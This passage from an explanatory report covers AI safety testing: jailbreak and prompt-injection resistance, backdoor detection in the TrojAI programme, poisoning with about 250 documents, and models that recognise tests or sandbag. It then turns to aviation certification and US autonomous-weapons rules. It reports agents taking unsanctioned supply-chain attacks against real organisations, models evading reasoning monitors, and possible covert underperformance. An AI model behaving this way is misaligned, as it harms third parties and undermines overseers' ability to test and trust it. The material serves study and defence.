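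Part of the gap arises because repeated attempts push high rates towards 100%, which shrinks the difference between two models. Training may explain another part. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red in the internal test, so that test may overstate Astra's resistance to attack. Gray Swan's attacks are more independent, but their creators developed them against earlier models. The rise from 11% to 81% in CAISI's testing suggests that red-teamers who worked on Astra itself could succeed considerably more often than 8.5% of the time.

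Astra still did better than its predecessor in both OpenAI's test and Gray Swan's, and the drop from 27.0% to 8.5% was measured on the same attacks for both models. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a separate set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as classifiers that monitor the conversation, may stop some of the requests that the model does not refuse.

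An agent that resists outside attackers may still act outside its instructions. The Astra system card reports that Astra took fewer unauthorised actions than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated office work. Later that month, UK AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks* (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results can be right because the tests covered different situations, but a customer who read only the system card would have missed UK AISI's finding.

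The two agencies also continue to test models jointly. They examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024, and in July 2026 they published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. They measured how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. They did not measure how easily someone could hijack it.

Testing AI systems for dangerous abilities is itself risky. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents at UK AISI took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. UK AISI disclosed the incident, investigated why the model Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, and tightened the security of its test environment.

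### Real progress, and no unbroken system

The UK government spoke of "huge strides" when it presented the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the report states that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. According to the report, these jailbreaks extracted forbidden information nearly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

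Testers still find attacks that work on every system, as "every system failed" says, but attacking the best-defended systems now takes much more effort, which is the progress that "huge strides" refers to. Which of these matters more depends on the threat model. Seven hours of expert work, with a high risk of losing the account along the way, may well deter a lone amateur, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, but for a well-funded team it is only one working day.

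Dziemian and colleagues point out that agents may process thousands of outside documents a day, so even attacks that rarely succeed can cause regular incidents if many of those documents are hostile. They recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted material away from the part of the system that chooses its actions. For example, a bank whose agent cannot make payments does not have to rely on the model to resist every hidden instruction to send money.

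Progress has been slowest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can cheaply train away the refusals and switch off any monitor, and the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Once open-weight models catch up, an attacker who wants those abilities no longer needs to jailbreak the closed model, so even a strong safeguard on it is useful for only a limited time. UK AISI therefore sees safeguards as a way to give defenders time to use the new abilities to repair their own systems.

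## Flaws that ordinary tests miss: planted backdoors and models that recognise a test

The red-teamers in the previous section could see when an attack worked, but some flaws stay inactive during tests, so a model that has them can pass every test. Someone may have planted a backdoor with a secret trigger. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in real use, without anyone planning it.

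### A yellow square on a stop sign

NIST explains backdoors with a classifier that tells stop signs from speed limit signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels each one "speed limit sign". The network learns to recognise ordinary signs, and it also learns that a yellow square means "speed limit".

Suppose the car maker buys this network and tests it on 3,000 photographs of ordinary signs. None of them shows the yellow square that triggers the flaw, so the network can score as well as a clean one. Testing more ordinary signs would not reveal the flaw either. To find it by testing, the car maker would have to guess the trigger, which could be any mark, pattern or colour filter.

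IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began work in 2020 on TrojAI, a programme to detect such backdoors, also known as trojans, before a model goes into use. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

### The competition rounds

In TrojAI's threat model, an organisation receives a finished model from an outside supplier and cannot see how the supplier trained it. Research teams wrote detectors, programs that examine a model and estimate the probability that it contains a backdoor. To test the detectors, the programme's evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

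The tasks included classifying images, analysing text, detecting malware and steering an agent through a simulated world. In one simulated world, the agent had to cross a grid without touching lava. The trigger was five lava squares arranged in a cross, and when a backdoored agent saw this pattern, it headed for the lava.

Each round came with a public set of example models and at least one hidden set. NIST ran the detectors on its own machines, cut off from the internet, so no team could inspect the hidden models by hand. Most rounds had a second hidden set, which showed whether a team had tuned its detector to the first hidden set through repeated submissions. IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard. The first image round supplied 1,000 example models. Some later rounds supplied only one clean model and one backdoored one, which is closer to what a real buyer might have.

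The main metric was the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The more successful of the two main approaches, *trigger inversion*, works backwards from the wrong answer. For the sign classifier, a detector could proceed as follows:

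1. Choose a possible target answer, such as "speed limit".
2. Place a small random patch on many clean photographs of other signs.
3. Calculate which changes to the patch would raise the score for "speed limit", make them, and repeat.
4. Do the same for every other answer the network can give, and compare the patches.

If a tiny patch turns almost every sign into "speed limit", and no patch works nearly as well for any other answer, the network probably has a backdoor. Searching for these patches takes a lot of computing power, and a person who looks at the resulting patch may not recognise it. In a 2024 competition, one TrojAI team used an image generator to make its reconstructed triggers clearer, and 100 people tried to identify them from eight options. Of these people, 92% identified a clownfish sticker, but only 5% identified a wood-grain texture.

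Language models need a different search because a trigger of five word pieces, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, has about 3 × 10²² possibilities. A tool called BAIT looks for the planted answer instead of the trigger. A model trained to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence tends to complete that sentence once it has the first word. BAIT therefore tries each word piece as the start of an answer to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same text for every prompt. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT reached an average AUC of 0.98, while older methods adapted to the task averaged 0.61.

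### Analysing the weights

The other approach looks for traces of the backdoor in the weights, without running the model. A backdoored sign classifier has to apply the label "speed limit" to real speed limit signs and to anything with a yellow square. Covering this wider range of images can leave unusually large positive weights for that label in the last layer. A detector can add up the weights for each label and check whether one total stands out.

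To build a more general detector, developers collect many clean and backdoored networks and train a simple classifier to tell them apart by their weights. Swapping two neurons, together with all their connections, complicates this task because it changes the position of the weights but not the network's behaviour. Sorting the weights by size removes this problem, and on one set of networks that read handwritten digits it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. If a supplier has adapted a well-known public model, the detector can also subtract the original weights and examine only what has changed.

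Such a detector is fast once trained, but it gives the buyer only a probability that the model has a backdoor, with no trigger to inspect. It also needs example models similar to the one under test.

### Detection results by model type

In the table, the trigger-inversion figures are the best team's AUC in each round. The weight-analysis figures come from a single method, which its developers applied to six rounds.

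| Type of model | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 0.86–0.93 | 0.99 |
| Text models | 0.92–0.95 | 0.97 |
| Object detectors | 0.93–0.96 | 0.52–0.96 |
| Agents in simulated worlds | 1.00 | 0.89–1.00 |
| Android malware detectors | 0.99 | – |
| Network-traffic classifiers | 0.71 | – |
| Large language models | 1.00 | – |

For the simulated agents, a method that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion measured how strongly each part of the scene influenced the agent's decisions, but did not reconstruct a trigger.

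Weight analysis scored 0.96 in one object-detection round and 0.52 in the next, which shows how badly a good detector can fail on new models. Detectors from one image round also often did poorly on models from another, and teams had to do a lot of work to adapt their methods to each new field.

A buyer would also meet far fewer backdoors than the contestants did. A detector with an AUC of 0.92 might catch 84% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 16% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, scanning all 1,000 would produce about 160 false alarms and have an 84% chance of catching the backdoored model.

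Some false alarms reveal real weaknesses. A network whose training pictures always show cows on grass may learn to recognise cows by the grass. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts natural trojans and warn that attackers may be able to exploit them like planted ones. Finding one is a false alarm for a buyer checking whether the supplier sabotaged the model, but it is still useful to anyone who wants the model to be secure.

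The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 test models. Four detectors earned that score. When the evaluators later ran them on another set of backdoored language models, which had not met the entry criteria for the round, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. This helps explain why Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" despite the perfect score of 1.00 in their results. Programme staff also tested no models close to the size of today's frontier models.

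A buyer who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. TrojAI scored each repair as the share of the backdoor's success that it eliminated, multiplied by the share of the model's normal performance that it preserved. For example, a repair that cuts the backdoor's success from 100% to 10% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. One method reached 0.97 on image classifiers, but the best entry on a leaderboard snapshot for language models scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved.

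### How many poisoned documents suffice

Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Earlier studies assumed that attackers would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. That would have made large models hard to poison, because they train on more text.

Researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor was harmless and made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

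With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at all four sizes. With 100, it did not. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens (word pieces), and the 250 documents contained about 420,000, so the poisoned share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

Under the older assumption of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean text. They saw a similar pattern in *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a finished model. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

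The study does not show that 250 documents would be enough to compromise a commercial assistant. It covers only simple backdoors and models of up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in initial training would survive developers' safety training before release. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data. Still, the result makes it less likely that size alone protects a model, since a larger collection of web text gives an attacker more places to put the same few documents.

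### What provenance checks add

Spot checks of the training data are unlikely to find so few documents. If the 260 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, a reviewer who read 10,000 random documents would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250. Developers can record the data's *provenance*, meaning where each part came from and who could have changed it, and then concentrate on the sources that strangers can edit.

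The provenance of weights matters too, because an attacker can download a public model, add a backdoor and upload the result under a similar name. Buyers can guard against this by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with one published by the original developer. They can also check that the network's structure matches the published design, which Reese and colleagues consider fairly straightforward. If the supplier has adapted a known model, a reliable copy of the original makes the weights easier to analyse.

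A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer published it, but not that the developer's training data was clean or that no employee tampered with the model. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend combining provenance checks with security testing before deployment, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring during use.

### When a model can tell a test from real use

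A model can also behave differently under test even if no attacker has tampered with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. The report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, describes this as a new challenge for safety testing.

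Testers use test results to predict how a model will behave in later use, and a bound such as the 3/*n* rule holds only if that use resembles the test. When the model treats the two as different situations, running more tests does not help.

An earlier experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), deliberately produced a similar effect. According to Reese and colleagues, the researchers trained models to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws into code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The experiment does not measure how often such behaviour arises without deliberate training.

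### A model that holds back

A model could also mislead testers by deliberately performing worse than it can, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by the AI news site Transformer, that if the model tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was already underperforming on safety-related tasks it did not like, though this was a concern rather than a measured result.

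If a model may hold back without saying so, its real ability could be higher than a low score on a test of dangerous abilities suggests. Tests of monitoring have the same weakness. Transformer reports researchers' warning that a misaligned model could mislead them about how well they can monitor it.

### More realistic tests and a look inside

One response is to make tests resemble real work more closely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited use inside the company in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began to monitor whole task runs before it restored limited access. Tests based on real incidents are probably harder for a model to tell from real use than invented ones, but they cover only problems that someone has already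 noticed. OpenAI found these failures through use, and the small number of users limited the possible damage.

Developers also monitor the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which can reveal a plan that the final answer does not mention. But OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade these monitors in tests that mostly instructed them to do so. It saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary, unrelated text. In its broader tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies mainly on training the model to behave well and treats the monitors as an extra layer of protection.

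A third method uses the numbers inside the model as it runs, rather than the written text. TrojAI's evaluators trained *probes*, small classifiers that estimate from one layer of a language model whether a planted behaviour is about to appear. With the best layer for each backdoor, the median AUC was 0.993 and the average 0.935. The signal was usually clear after the first few of the model's 32 layers. Reliability depended heavily on how the evaluators had planted the backdoor, with an average AUC of 0.998 for one training method and 0.865 for another.

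These scores are much better than a buyer could expect, because the evaluators knew each trigger and could train the probe on examples of it. Another technique, the *sparse autoencoder*, separates a model's internal activity into individual features without labelled examples, but Reese and colleagues report that isolating a particular backdoor this way can be difficult. Labelled examples are even harder to obtain for behaviour that nobody planted, since testers first have to catch the model doing it.

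## Aviation: a regulator that names formal methods

An aircraft supplier has to convince a regulator, whereas the testers in the previous sections mostly chose their own methods and decided when to stop. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has named formal methods as one way to give it evidence about a neural network. It developed this position partly by working with the avionics company Collins Aerospace on a network that estimates how long an aircraft part will last.

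### Predicting when a bearing will wear out

The network estimates the *remaining useful life* of a mechanical bearing from sensor readings taken over time. With a good estimate, an airline can replace a bearing when it is worn instead of at fixed intervals. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) offers the network as a public test problem for verification tools, and Collins entered three versions of it in the annual verification competition.

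All three are convolutional networks, which slide the same small sets of weights along the readings to pick up a pattern wherever it occurs. They have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs, according to Kaulen and colleagues. The largest has about 20 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. Each network outputs a single number, the estimated life.

Collins wrote three kinds of property for these networks. The first, robustness, limits how far the estimate may move when some readings change. Suppose the network estimates 300 hours from 400 recorded readings. A robustness property might let 16 of them vary by up to 40%, hold the other 384 at their recorded values, and require the estimate to stay between 270 and 330 hours. If one of the 16 was recorded as 2.0, it could be anything from 1.2 to 2.8. The 16 readings and the 40% are the upper limits in the benchmark, but the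 hours are invented. Testing all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of lowest and highest values would be easy but would miss the points in between, which a proof covers.

Monotonicity means that stronger signs of wear must not lengthen the estimated life. For this property, the benchmark shifts readings by 5% to 20% from a recorded point. An if-then property requires the estimate to fall within an expected range whenever the inputs lie within certain ranges, which are not centred on a recorded point.

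A network that predicted 300 hours of remaining life for every bearing would satisfy every robustness and monotonicity property, much as a program that always outputs "stop" can have high certified accuracy. The network would fail an if-then property that requires a short predicted life for a badly worn bearing.

### What Collins and EASA could prove

Collins and EASA published a joint report on this work, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), in April 2023. According to EASA's summary of the results, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help show that a model is stable and robust and behaves as intended. The team demonstrated this on the bearing network, using statistical techniques in support, for example to assess data quality. But the tools need further development, and models with very many inputs need more research.

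Ideally, engineers would prove that the bearing network is stable for every possible set of readings. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) replaced this global property with many local ones, each defined around a point in the test dataset. They combined abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes interval bounds, with simulations that search for counterexamples. They left the question of how closely the local properties approximate the global one to future work. The local proofs do not cover any type of bearing failure that is missing from the test data.

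### Why tracing requirements to code fails

Developers of conventional avionics software follow the DO-178C standard. They break each requirement down until a programmer can implement it, and they record which code implements which requirement. Reviewers can follow these links in both directions, so they can find code that no requirement calls for and that may do something unintended. Developers also measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that their tests have run. If tests written from the requirements never run a line, either a requirement is missing or the line should not be there.

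Neither check works for the bearing network. Cofer (2023), a Collins engineer, explains in the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that layers, neurons and weights do not represent design choices that anyone could trace to a requirement. Full coverage is far too easy to reach because the same few lines of code compute every neuron, so one set of readings can execute all of those lines. If some neurons receive positive sums and others negative ones, that single test also covers both outcomes of the ReLU. The developer can then report 100% coverage despite having learned almost nothing about how the network responds to other readings.

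Since 2011, DO-178C has had a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which developers can use to replace some tests with proofs. For a trained network, the harder question is what to prove when the requirements do not specify the behaviour in detail.

### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's replacement is *learning assurance*. As Aviation Today (2021) reported when the idea was new, it shifts attention to the data and the training, and above all to whether what the network learned from samples carries over to data it has not seen. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. EASA draws a W, because the developer has to train and verify a model before implementing it. For the bearing network, the steps are roughly these:

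1. Write the requirements and define the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the network must work, such as the types of bearing and the range of each sensor.
2. Collect the data and check that they are correct, complete and representative of that domain. Keep the data for the final checks separate from the training data.
3. Choose the network's design, the training method and the measures of success.
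4. Train the network and verify the result.
5. Convert the trained model into the *inference model*, the version that runs on the intended hardware.
6. Verify that the inference model still has the properties of the trained one.
7. Review the data and the learning process again, and test the complete system against the original requirements.

Developers can use formal methods as a *means of compliance*, a way to show that a product meets a requirement. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) note that EASA's guidance recommends them for managing the learning process and verifying the inference model. The second use is important because the inference model is a converted version of the trained model, and rounding in the converted version can invalidate a proof about the trained one.

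Cofer describes three things to verify in the trained model. *Stability* means that small changes around the training points do not cause large changes in the output. *Robustness* concerns inputs near the edge of the operational domain, and *generalisation* concerns inputs that lie inside the domain but between the training points. By these definitions, the competition's "robustness" properties mostly concern stability. Proof tools suit stability best because the engineer can draw a box around each training point.

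Generalisation is harder to prove, and developers usually settle for a statistical bound. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a Collins method that aims for a mathematical guarantee instead. No theorem can establish that the data represent real bearings, because that depends on how they were collected. The EU-funded research project MLEAP therefore looked at data quality alongside generalisation and robustness. EASA chose three test cases for it: speech recognition for air traffic control, drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, and visual inspection for maintenance.

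### When tests are enough

The amount of evidence required depends on how serious a failure would be. Avionics engineers assign software a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where the consequences are minor, and E, where there are none. Cofer proposes starting with level D systems and with simple networks. At level D, black-box tests against the requirements could suffice, perhaps with a description of the operational domain, the datasets and the basic architecture. Simple networks could be used at levels up to A, but only after the full learning assurance process and with a justification that they have no unintended behaviour, which could come from formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. In Cofer's view, complex networks such as those that process camera images cannot yet meet these objectives.

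Dense testing works only with few inputs. Testing every combination of 100 values for each of five inputs would take 10 billion runs, which is feasible for a tiny network. The bearing network has at least 400 inputs, which is too many for dense testing and far more than Cofer has in mind for a simple network.

The estimates are currently used for maintenance on the ground, where an airline may earn *maintenance credit*, permission to let monitoring change or replace a scheduled task. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) explains that this credit is limited to tasks that do not affect safety, and that the operator's authority must validate the algorithm. A wrong estimate should therefore cost money without endangering lives, so a regulator may need only good tests. Ladner and colleagues also mention showing such estimates to pilots during flight. A wrong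 estimate could then affect a pilot's decision, and the case for formal proof would be much stronger.

How much people rely on the output also matters. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, suggests that an AI tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If a mechanic still inspects every bearing on the usual schedule, the network is an extra source of information. If the airline skips inspections because of the network's estimate, EASA would want evidence in proportion to the risk.

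For more critical functions, a developer can also put a conventional system around the network. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance network from Boeing that engineers analysed with Marabou, a proof tool. The analysis showed that the network always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. In a related demonstration, Collins ran a backup planner beside a neural network, with a monitor that predicted where each plan would lead and chose between them. Collins also tried this with a deliberately defective network. The safety argument then rests largely on the monitor and the backup, which engineers can check with traditional methods. The weak point is the monitor's prediction of what the other aircraft will do.

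### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks for

ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard on assessing the robustness of neural networks, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods. It is not specific to aviation.

The engineer first has to state a bounded domain, which is the exact set of inputs the claim covers. For the bearing network, this could be all inputs in which 16 readings vary by 40%. The engineer then has to state a criterion that a tool can check. The standard describes four kinds. Stability means that the output stays within a limit over the whole domain, and sensitivity is how strongly the output responds to changes in the inputs. Relevance concerns which inputs drive the result. An estimate of bearing life that depended mainly on the flight number would fail on relevance even if it were stable. Reachability applies to a network that acts in an environment, and concerns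 whether it can ever arrive in a given state, such as a near collision.

The engineer must then choose a method that works on the network's architecture, because a tool built for ReLUs may not work on other designs. The standard also covers the rest of the system's life, including deployment and operation, because an earlier proof may no longer apply after the network is retrained or its conditions of use change.

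ISO/IEC 24029-2 sets no pass mark. The developer and the regulator decide whether 30 hours is an acceptable error for a bearing and how many recorded points an engineer must cover.

### The rules in 2026

European aviation law binds Collins and its customers whether or not a product contains AI, but EASA's detailed AI requirements are not yet in force. The main document developers can use today is EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from March 2024. Level 1 AI assists a person, and level 2 AI works with a person as a team. EASA states that this guidance is not definitive and that following it does not guarantee approval. The guidance can still affect a certification project, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, which addresses a particular issue in a single project.

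EASA took the first step towards formal requirements on 10 November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as aviation's response to the EU AI Act. The proposal contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance, and guidance. An acceptable means of compliance shows one way to meet a requirement, and an applicant may propose another. Even after adoption, developers could therefore probably use something other than a formal proof if it gave equally good evidence.

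Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal would apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. EASA (2026) also opened a third version of its guidance for comment until 12 August. This version adds guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on operations with no human user present.

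Developers also have no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools and methods meet EASA's objectives, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). A joint standard from the American body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), could fill part of this gap. Their committee began work in 2019 and first produced SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, an analysis of why existing standards cannot be used reliably for AI. The joint standard was still a draft in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026. EUROCAE scheduled the supporting information for a year later.

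In 2023 the draft was numbered AS6983. Its newer prefix, ARP, is the one SAE uses for recommended practices, so the standard will be voluntary. That may make little difference, because DO-178C is voluntary too, yet US and European regulators accept it as a means of compliance and almost everyone follows it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees with EASA that traditional design assurance is not enough for machine learning, according to its web page *Technical Discipline*. Its 2024 roadmap is a strategy and imposes no obligations on applicants. FAA (2024) wants to use existing regulation as far as possible and distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The bearing network is learned AI. For learning AI, the FAA thinks it may need new rules, such as repeated certification, according to Military &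 Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. It also wants to gain experience on experimental aircraft before anyone uses AI on scheduled passenger flights.

The FAA has not committed to a W-shaped process. In a 2026 report it sponsored, Paul, Prince and colleagues tried a different approach, Overarching Properties, on an AI system that helps an aircraft line up with a runway. The developer has to argue that the stated behaviour is what users need, that the system does what is stated, and that anything else it does is harmless. The third is the hardest to argue for a neural network. The developer can choose the evidence for it, such as a proof, a large set of tests or a monitor with a backup.

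## Government use: testing rules for weapons and public services

EASA judges products that other organisations build and fly, but a government that uses AI itself often buys the system, operates it and decides whether the tests were good enough. It can also grant itself exceptions. The US military has published detailed rules for its weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator.

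A drone that searches an area for enemy tanks and attacks any it finds without human approval would count as autonomous. A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by a soldier would be semi-autonomous. The directive covers both, but not cyber weapons or mines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy does not prohibit weapons like the drone, contrary to a number of news reports.

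### What the tests must show

Every weapon under the directive must go through "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic testing. For the drone, verification would check that it meets its written requirements, such as never leaving the search area. Validation would check whether those requirements suit a real battlefield, where civilians may be driving among the tanks. Engineers run developmental tests while they are still designing the drone, and ordinary troops then use it in operational tests.

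Together with training and doctrine, this work must provide "sufficient confidence" that the drone will function as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes realistic countermeasures. The drone must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, break off, or request an operator's input. It must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

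The requirement about adaptive enemies is hard to meet. An enemy could put out decoys, jam the drone's signals, or paint a tank so that the drone's classifier labels it a lorry. As in CAISI's hijacking tests, the result depends heavily on how inventive the testers are. A drone that ignores every decoy in the test may still target one that the enemy invents later.

The directive's definition of failure includes failures caused by enemy infiltration of the supply chain, which would cover a backdoor in the drone's network. Realistic trials alone are unlikely to reveal such a backdoor.

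Testers must also analyse unanticipated behaviour, repeatedly test resistance to cyberattacks, and confirm that the military can rapidly reprogram the AI with new data. If an enemy's new decoy works, the drone will need a quick update.

### Two senior reviews

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development starts and again before the military puts them into operational use.

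| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | The tests have assessed performance and reliability under those conditions, and have shown that the military can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
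| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its interface and the training allow it |
| Failures and security | The design minimises failures | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in the environment, the data and the use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Legal review |

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles can be exempt if an operator supervises it and can stop it. Weapons that defend drones or uncrewed boats by targeting equipment are exempt under the same supervision. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt.

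In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews. The waiver does not cover the testing rules, which are in a separate section and apply to every programme. The rules would therefore let the army deploy the tank-hunting drone without the three officials' approval, but not without tests. A waiver still weakens the tests in practice, because it removes the review by officials who would have judged whether the tests were good enough.

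Outsiders know little about how the reviews work. According to Breaking Defense, no weapon had been required to go through one by 2019. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed since the update. Congress has since required more disclosure to its members. According to the text of the law in the legislative database AGORA, the department must send Congress an annual report through the end of 2029 listing every lethal autonomous weapon that senior officials have approved or exempted by waiver, with dates. A provision for fiscal year 2026 also requires that Congress be notified of waivers.

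### When a change calls for new tests

After a weapon passes its first operational tests, any later change to it must undergo appropriate verification and testing to ensure that critical safety features still work, using automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as one example of what can cause such changes.

The amount of retesting depends on the drone's operating states, which might be "searching", "tracking", "attacking" and "returning". If an update adds a "waiting on the ground" state, testers have to check how the drone behaves in it. A table called the state transition matrix records which states can follow which. An update that let the drone go straight from "searching" to "attacking" would change this table, and the Pentagon's test office could then order new operational tests of the whole system.

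The drone needs two new senior reviews if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially from those approved that the approval no longer covers them. An army that wanted to use its desert drone in a city would probably need new reviews. The directive lets officials decide what counts as "substantially" different, and a series of small updates could add up to a large change without any one of them clearly requiring new reviews.

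### No number and no method

The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while the weapon still fulfils its mission. It does not state how often a weapon may attack the wrong target, and it contains no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. An under secretary oversees the setting of those thresholds.

The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the error rate allowed. By the 3/*n* rule, 60 realistic trials without a wrong target would support an upper bound of 5% on the error rate, while a bound of 0.1% would take 3,000. Either result could count as "sufficient confidence", a phrase that the Arms Control Association found six times in the 2023 directive and not at all in the 2012 original.

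The department could set a threshold for each weapon and publish at least the method for choosing it. A single threshold for all weapons would make little sense, since a gun that protects a ship at sea endangers fewer bystanders than a drone over a town. The directive does not prescribe proofs, statistical tests or red teaming, whereas EASA's guidance recommends formal methods for particular steps.

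Critics disagree about what the 2023 revision achieved. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered its process serious but its response to the ethical, legal and security risks inadequate. The Arms Control Association thought it made the requirements stricter but also gave developers a road map for getting autonomous weapons approved. Both assessments can be true, because a clear procedure helps mediocre weapons get approved as well as good ones if there is no fixed standard for passing.

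### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff by about half. This office oversees standards for realistic tests and approves the test plans of major weapons programmes. The Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and develops autonomous systems, rose to roughly $54 billion from an initial $225 million. Because the directive's testing duties have not changed, a smaller staff will have to check many more weapons.

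Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with coercive actions that the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented. If a vendor cannot exclude a use for which it considers its model unreliable, the military has to detect that unreliability in its own tests.

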